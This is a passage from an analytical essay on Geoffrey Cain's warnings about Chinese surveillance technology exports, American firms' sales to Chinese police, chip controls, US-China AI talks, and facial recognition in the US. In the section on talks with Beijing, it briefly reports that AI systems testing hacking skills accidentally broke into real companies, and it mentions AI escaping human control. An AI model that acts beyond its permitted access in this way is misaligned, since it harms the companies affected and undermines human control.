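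The most careful comparison is by Beraja and colleagues, who started with sources collected by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and then searched for deals by thousands of surveillance companies. Because some countries trade more with China in general, they compared surveillance AI with other advanced technologies, such as robotics. By this measure, autocracies and weak democracies were about 22 percentage points more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China. American exports did not show this pattern.

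They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher. They found no such link for imports of American surveillance AI, for Chinese exports of other advanced technologies, or in mature democracies. This is the best evidence that some governments buy the technology to control their people, since ordinary crime-fighting would not explain why they turn to China when protests break out.

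China's surveillance AI deals are split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. Greitens found safe city projects in France and Germany as well as in Laos and Saudi Arabia. Both IBM and Huawei had city projects in the Philippines. This pattern doesn't fit Cain's picture of a world divided between countries that use Chinese surveillance technology and countries that impose sanctions on it.

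### Whether repression rises afterwards

It is harder to show that the technology makes a country more repressive, because a government planning a crackdown may buy it for that purpose. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest saw a bigger decline in the quality of their elections. They don't claim that the imports caused the decline, and both may be part of the same effort to hold on to power. Imports of American surveillance AI were associated with a decline of similar size, though that estimate is less precise.

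They also found that only 1 of the 21 countries that imported more than the median amount of AI during unrest became a full democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. These numbers are small, and the heavier importers may have been less likely to democratise anyway.

Carter and Carter come closer to measuring an effect. They use a statistical method called generalised synthetic control to estimate how repression would have developed in each recipient country without Huawei technology, based on the country's own past and on trends in countries without such projects. They then compare this estimate with what happened. They found that Huawei's projects increased digital surveillance, internet shutdowns, online censorship and the targeting of people for their posts in autocracies, but had no such effects in democracies. They also found no link between repression and the growth of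 digital networks in general.

This partly supports Cain's claim about governments with weak checks on their power. About 90 percent of the projects by value were in communications, so the study is better evidence about Huawei's networks than about its safe city cameras. It also measures online repression, which is very different from mass detention. The method accounts for many differences between countries, but it can't fully rule out that some governments bought the equipment because they had already decided to crack down.

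### The argument that buyers matter more than China

Some researchers questioned China-centred explanations of this trade before Cain's book came out. Steven Feldstein (2020), who studies digital repression at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that Chinese companies were "willing partners" in Uganda and Serbia. But he points out that both governments already had strong reasons to use digital tools against their opponents. They would probably have looked for another supplier if Huawei had refused.

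Governments can easily buy surveillance technology from companies outside China. Beraja and colleagues found that the average autocracy or weak democracy made 8.5 surveillance AI deals, only 2.2 of them with Chinese companies. German companies came second to Chinese ones in deals for "smart city" systems, and an Israeli company supplied Brazil's federal police. Kyrgyzstan turned down a $60 million safe city project from Huawei in 2018 and chose a Russian company for the $34 million first phase of its own project. By the next year, the project's cameras were recognising faces.

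Buyers also have ordinary reasons to choose Huawei. Its telecommunications equipment can be up to 30 percent cheaper than competitors'. Greitens notes that the decision-maker is often a mayor or provincial governor who wants to reduce crime before the next election, and that ready-made Chinese systems are quick to install.

Safe city systems may not work as well as claimed. Huawei said that crime fell by 46 percent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its systems covered. CSIS found that police figures showed a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, and that by 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024), Feldstein says that security agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do and struggle to share data with one another.

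Local institutions affect how a government uses the systems it buys. Costa Rica was the fourth-largest recipient in Carter and Carter's data. Its president quietly set up a unit that collected citizens' confidential data from other government bodies, but prosecutors raided his offices in 2020 and he closed the unit. Weaker democracies restrain their governments less reliably. Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the same research, gives India as an example of a democracy that often shuts down the internet.

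This argument explains most of the trade, but not why unrest leads governments to Chinese suppliers in particular. Chinese state loans and subsidies also help make the systems affordable, so China does more than meet demand. The Atlantic Council's *China's Surveillance Ecosystem and the Global Spread of Its Tools* (2022) concludes that buyers have their own ambitions but that Beijing's promotion influences what they adopt. Chinese sales do make repression easier for some governments, as Cain warns, but he is wrong to treat the systems as having one purpose everywhere.

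### The Geedge leak and later exports

Documents leaked from Geedge Networks in September 2025 describe something closer to the IJOP than to a normal safe city system. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, and exported systems to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan. In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) found that the company's technology combines a person's internet traffic, location and social connections in a single profile.

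Its researchers were also studying whether large language models could use such data to predict what "harmful" people might do next. This is the predictive policing that Cain describes, but the files don't make clear how well it works. Nor do they establish that the foreign customers for the company's surveillance systems received a working prediction tool.

Myanmar shows why buying a safe city system to fight crime can still be risky, since the next government may not share the buyer's intentions. Its officials had presented safe city projects as a way to control crime. Huawei sold 335 cameras for the capital, Naypyidaw, according to Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep*, but said it did not supply the software that recognised faces and number plates. In February 2021 the army, which already controlled the police, overthrew the elected government.

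China now exports police training as well as equipment. The Strauss Center's *China's Authoritarian Exports* (2025) page notes that researchers working with the University of Texas published a study in October 2026 of police training facilities that China has built in developing countries. Training could matter more to Cain's argument than cameras, because Xinjiang's system depended heavily on what officers did with the information it collected.

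### Whether Beijing can get the data

Cain told Roughol that China's National Security Law and National Intelligence Law essentially make it a crime for a company to refuse a request for intelligence. He said that if Beijing wanted data on everyone in Moscow, Huawei would have to hand over whatever its servers held. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 does require organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Greitens agrees that the Chinese government could obtain any user data a Chinese company could access.

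But the law doesn't give a company access to data that a foreign government keeps for itself. Malta's safe city project, for example, said it would store all its data in Malta and that Huawei would have no direct access, even for technical support. The Philippine interior minister promised that only Filipinos would handle the data. Greitens found no systematic public information on how many contracts include such protections, and buyers can rely on them only to the extent that they can check compliance.

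The risk is greater when Huawei also provides the servers. CSIS's *Huawei’s Global Cloud Strategy* found that 77 percent of the company's deals for cloud infrastructure and online government services were in countries rated "partly free" or "not free". Secret access to the equipment would be another source of risk. In early 2020 American officials said Huawei could covertly enter mobile networks through access points meant for the police, which Huawei denied. The officials did not say how often, if ever, they had seen this happen. Benson and Goldstein, who had the same concern, found no evidence in the Geedge files that China was secretly collecting data from the exported systems.

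The law therefore supports Cain's claim that Chinese companies would find it hard to refuse Beijing, but not his suggestion that a tourist in Kenya or Uganda could expect China to be watching. Whether China could watch would depend on who runs the system and where the data is stored, which most governments have not made public.

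## What Cain wants democracies to do, and what has been done

Cain blames democracies as well as China. He says that their leaders expected trade to make China freer, that their companies helped build its surveillance, and that their laws have fallen behind the technology at home.

### The bet on trade

Cain told Roughol that the West was living with the results of two or three decades of "naivety over free trade". After the Cold War, Western governments believed that open markets would spread democracy, and China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Cain said authoritarian governments instead used the money from trade to stay in power, while Western companies came to depend on Chinese suppliers, some of which used forced labour.

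Cain is right that China grew far richer without becoming more democratic, but this doesn't show that less trade would have made it freer. South Korea and Taiwan also grew rich by exporting, and both became democracies, while North Korea has stayed totalitarian with very little trade.

### American technology in Chinese policing

In his 2023 Senate testimony, Cain gave two main examples of American companies that had helped Chinese surveillance. One was Thermo Fisher, a science company that sold DNA equipment to police in Xinjiang, who were collecting genetic data from Uyghurs on a huge scale. AP reported in 2025 that the company had stopped sales in Xinjiang in 2021, two years before Cain testified, and in Tibet in 2024, but was still promoting its kits to police elsewhere in China. Thermo Fisher said that the kits cannot "distinguish among specific ethnic groups". This only partly answers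 the criticism, because police who take blood from Uyghurs already know that those people are Uyghur.

His other example was Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory in Beijing. Some of the people it trained went on to found or run SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, Chinese AI companies that the US later sanctioned over human rights abuses. This is weaker evidence, since a laboratory can't control what its former researchers do. Microsoft could only have ruled this out by not training Chinese researchers at all.

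AP's main investigation, published in September 2025, supports Cain much better than his own examples do. For *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) used tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases and interviewed more than 100 engineers, officials, police officers and others. He found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government bodies and surveillance companies over 25 years. German, Japanese and Korean companies also sold it, but the Americans were by far the biggest suppliers.

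One of the products was i2, IBM's software for police intelligence work. IBM licensed a Shanghai company, Landasoft, to sell it to Chinese police. Landasoft then copied i2, according to the leaked emails, and its version powered the IJOP, Xinjiang's police data platform. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has no record of i2 sales to Xinjiang's police.

Some companies also advertised their products as tools of control. In 2019 Dell promoted a laptop with "all-race recognition" on its Chinese social media account. IBM cited the 2009 Urumqi riots in its marketing and promised to help officials "prevent problems before they happen". IBM now calls any such dealings "old, stale interactions" and says it has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Microsoft said it found no evidence that it had knowingly sold technology to the military or police for updates to the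 Golden Shield. Most of the companies that replied said they had obeyed export laws.

The US banned exports of military and police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, but Kang reports that the ban doesn't account for newer technologies or for general-purpose products that police can also use. AP (2025) reported in October that the US government had allowed and even helped American companies to sell technology used for surveillance in China. Cain's complaint about complacent companies therefore applies just as much to the officials who were supposed to regulate them.

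American sales fell considerably from 2019, and Chinese companies have since replaced some of the equipment. But police systems still use Nvidia and Intel chips, and local contractors still maintain older IBM, Dell and Cisco products. New rules would come too late to stop the surveillance system from being built, but they could make it harder to maintain and upgrade.

### How his remedies changed

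In 2021 Cain thought the root of the problem was financial secrecy. He told Roughol that sanctions on Chinese technology were "a good first step" but only a superficial fix, because corrupt officials could hide their money in places like the Cayman Islands and Delaware. He told Strangio that Britain and the US should make companies register the real names of their owners, so that governments could find and freeze the money. Registration might frighten individual officials, but it wouldn't cut off funding for the surveillance, which the Chinese state pays for from public budgets.

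That November, Cain asked Congress for more conventional measures: subsidies for American chipmakers, a ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang, and regular public reports giving the evidence for sanctions on foreign companies. The Commerce Department often gave little detail about why it had blacklisted a company, which made its decisions hard to check.

By 2023 he had dropped financial secrecy and concentrated on keeping technology and talent away from China. He asked the Senate subcommittee for four things:

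- American leadership in setting democratic standards for AI, through the United Nations and other international bodies.
- Public reports by American companies on the human rights risks of their work in China, and prison for some executives who help to develop AI there.
- The separation of Chinese-owned apps' American businesses from their parent companies.
- A formal chip alliance with South Korea, Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands.

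In May 2026 Cain told Chicago's Morning Answer, a talk show, that letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to about half a dozen Chinese companies was a serious mistake. He said many of the companies were already under American sanctions and would use the chips for surveillance and military expansion.

### Laws that passed

Congress has passed much of what Cain asked for, but there is no evidence that he was responsible. For example, the Senate had approved its own forced-labour bill four months before he recommended one, and the chip subsidy bill dated from 2020.

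President Biden signed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act in December 2021. Since June 2022, American customs officers have had to presume that anything made even partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour, unless the importer proves otherwise. Cain hoped the law would press China to scale back its surveillance. China doesn't seem to have scaled it back, since Xinjiang's government was still buying surveillance technology in 2025.

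The CHIPS and Science Act followed in August 2022, with about $39 billion in grants for chip factories in the US. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted some of Intel's grants into a stake of about 10 percent in the company. Building more chips at home makes the US less dependent on Asia, but it doesn't directly affect what police in Xinjiang can buy.

Cain considered hidden company ownership the deeper problem, and the US has since weakened its rules on disclosing it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, before his interviews that year. It required millions of small companies to tell the Treasury who really owned them, although the public could not see the records. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the US, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there. Britain, by contrast, began in 2022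 to require foreign companies that own British property to name their owners on a public register.

TikTok's American business has partly separated from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. Cain called the app a national security threat in a 2022 essay for The Free Press, and his Senate testimony cited a report that it had been used to spy on journalists at Forbes. An April 2024 law required ByteDance to sell the business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcement. In January 2026 a joint venture took over the business, with Oracle, the investment company Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX as its main investors. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the venture. Cain wanted a separate company that the CCP couldn't meddle with, and the licence leaves some doubt about whether the venture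 is one. The deal did not cover the shopping app Temu, which he also named.

Cain's hopes for global standards have made little progress. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the US opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Asia Times (2026) reported. Cain had warned in 2023 that China would gain influence over the rules if the US gave up its leadership.

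### Whether to talk to Beijing

Cain disagrees most sharply with the AI industry about cooperating with China. When Sam Altman asked China in 2023 to help shape safety rules, Cain replied that the US should abandon the "misguided idealism" of working with Chinese companies and government bodies. He called cooperation "handing the keys to the CCP" because he thought China would use whatever it learned for repression.

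The case for talks between the United States and China is that an AI system that escaped control in one country could damage computer networks in the other, whose government might mistake the accident for an attack. In a 2026 column for The Spectator, Cain wrote that AI systems built to test their hacking skills had accidentally broken into real companies twice within two weeks. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to start talking regularly before a serious incident forces them to.

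Talks of this kind require little trust. The US and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 while aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Telling a rival that an AI system has escaped human control also reveals much less than joint research would. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite American accusations that China steals AI technology.

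The two governments have started on this. They held talks on AI in September 2026, even as Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). After Xi visited Washington later that week, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another exchange by November. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

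At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they also agreed on basic guardrails, which would go well beyond what the governments announced in September. That report needs better confirmation. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December.

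Cain's objection is much stronger against sharing technology with a rival than against talking to one. A government can warn a rival about accidents and still refuse to sell it chips. The US did nearly this in November 2026, when it tightened its chip rules three days before Trump met Xi.

Cain has better grounds for worrying about what China gains politically. He said Xi mainly wanted the May summit in Beijing to make China look like America's equal. Friendly summits may also push human rights aside. In November 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the CCP, argued that the US was already giving human rights less weight in its China policy, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's surveillance system*.

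### Prison for executives

Cain's proposal for criminal liability would cover business activities "likely to support, directly or indirectly," human rights abuses by the CCP. Executives could go to prison for helping to develop any form of AI with a Chinese partner if the CCP would probably use it for oppression. But Cain also told the senators that China would "inevitably" use advanced AI applications this way. If he is right, almost any AI partnership with a Chinese company would be a crime, including one on medical scans or crop disease.

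Companies already object to much narrower liability. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China has banned, sued Cisco for allegedly helping the police track them. Cisco denied the allegation. In September 2025 the company was asking the Supreme Court to stop the case, and it told AP that such claims could "open the floodgates" to lawsuits over legal exports of ordinary products. The argument is reasonable for ordinary products, since a company that sells a million servers can't follow each one, but it is a poor defence for a company that designs or advertises a product for repression.

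A law could use this distinction by punishing executives who knowingly sell to police units involved in abuses, or who market products for tracking ethnic minorities, and leaving other sales to export controls. Cain's proposed reports would help, because an executive who had signed a report on the risks could hardly claim ignorance of them. Congress had made little progress on this by September 2025, when Senator Josh Hawley told AP he thought it would eventually have to subpoena technology companies.

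### Chip controls and self-reliance

The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Cain told the Senate that this had put China "generations behind". Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, so some of the coordination he wanted happened without a formal alliance.

The Trump administration then loosened the controls. In 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. That December it approved sales of Nvidia's second-most-powerful chip in return for a quarter of the proceeds, according to The New Republic's *Trump's New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. Chinese companies could also use American chips without importing them by renting computing power in Malaysian data centres. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the Commerce Department began to close that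 route in November 2026 by requiring licences for data centres in Malaysia and four other countries.

Cain doesn't support every restriction. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two most advanced models. Cain objected in The Spectator that the order treated a researcher in London as no less dangerous than one in China or Iran.

Critics say that chip controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warns in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* (2026) that sweeping new limits could weaken American chipmakers and help their Chinese rivals. He prefers targeted enforcement. China is trying to replace foreign chips. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40 percent of a company's computing costs if it uses Chinese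 AI chips and 30 percent if it doesn't, according to Lawfare.

But the controls have also hurt Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in Transformer's *Donald Trump is making Chinese AI great again*. Controls can both deprive Chinese companies of computing power now and give them a reason to develop substitutes later. Repeatedly changing the rules may be the worst choice, because Chinese companies can stock up on American chips while their government still has good reason to want Chinese-made ones.

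Whichever effect is larger, chip controls are a poor remedy for the surveillance that Cain reported. Xinjiang's police built their system years before today's most advanced chips existed, using software that Cain calls crude. Better chips could still help police search video and combine records faster, so the controls may limit future surveillance. Much of the argument for the controls is military. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, warns that the chips could threaten American military superiority.

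### Surveillance at home

Cain told Strangio that the mixture of fast-moving technology, strongmen and powerful companies could come to "stable democracies in the West, too". He told Congress the same year that surveillance technology was developing faster than democracies could write laws for it. Two years later he was more confident about the US, telling the Senate that Americans, unlike people in China, had due process and "checks and balances that can guard against data overreach".

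Those protections failed Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee. According to *The Digital Panopticon* (Fox, 2026), she spent more than five months in jail after facial recognition linked her to a crime in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. A lawful police force is supposed to check a computer's suggestion before jailing someone, but in her case the checks came far too late.

Fox, who works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also describes the spread of cameras that read number plates. In Colorado, police have repeatedly stopped one driver because cameras misread his plate and linked it to a warrant. Officers around the country have used location databases to stalk former partners. Fox thinks these networks follow the same logic as those in authoritarian states. Charles Fain Lehman of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the American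 networks deter crime by making criminals more likely to be caught, and that oversight sets them apart from China's.

Lehman is right that the difference is large. The American press reported Lipps's case, and the city of Chandler, Arizona, stopped using its plate readers. Nobody in Xinjiang could report such a case or shut down such a system. But oversight needs rules, and the US has few national ones. Tim Burchett, a Republican congressman, has introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying or using automated surveillance systems such as plate-reader networks. The European Union has gone further. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned software that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based only on their profile or personality, and has limited police use of live facial recognition in public places.

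Cain's programme does little about any of this. Of his four proposals to the Senate, only the one on democratic standards could affect how American police use AI, and he presented it mainly as a way to keep China from writing the rules. The others would not cover an American-made camera sold to an American police department for use at home. A law requiring police to find independent evidence before arresting someone on a facial-recognition match would have helped Lipps more than all four proposals.
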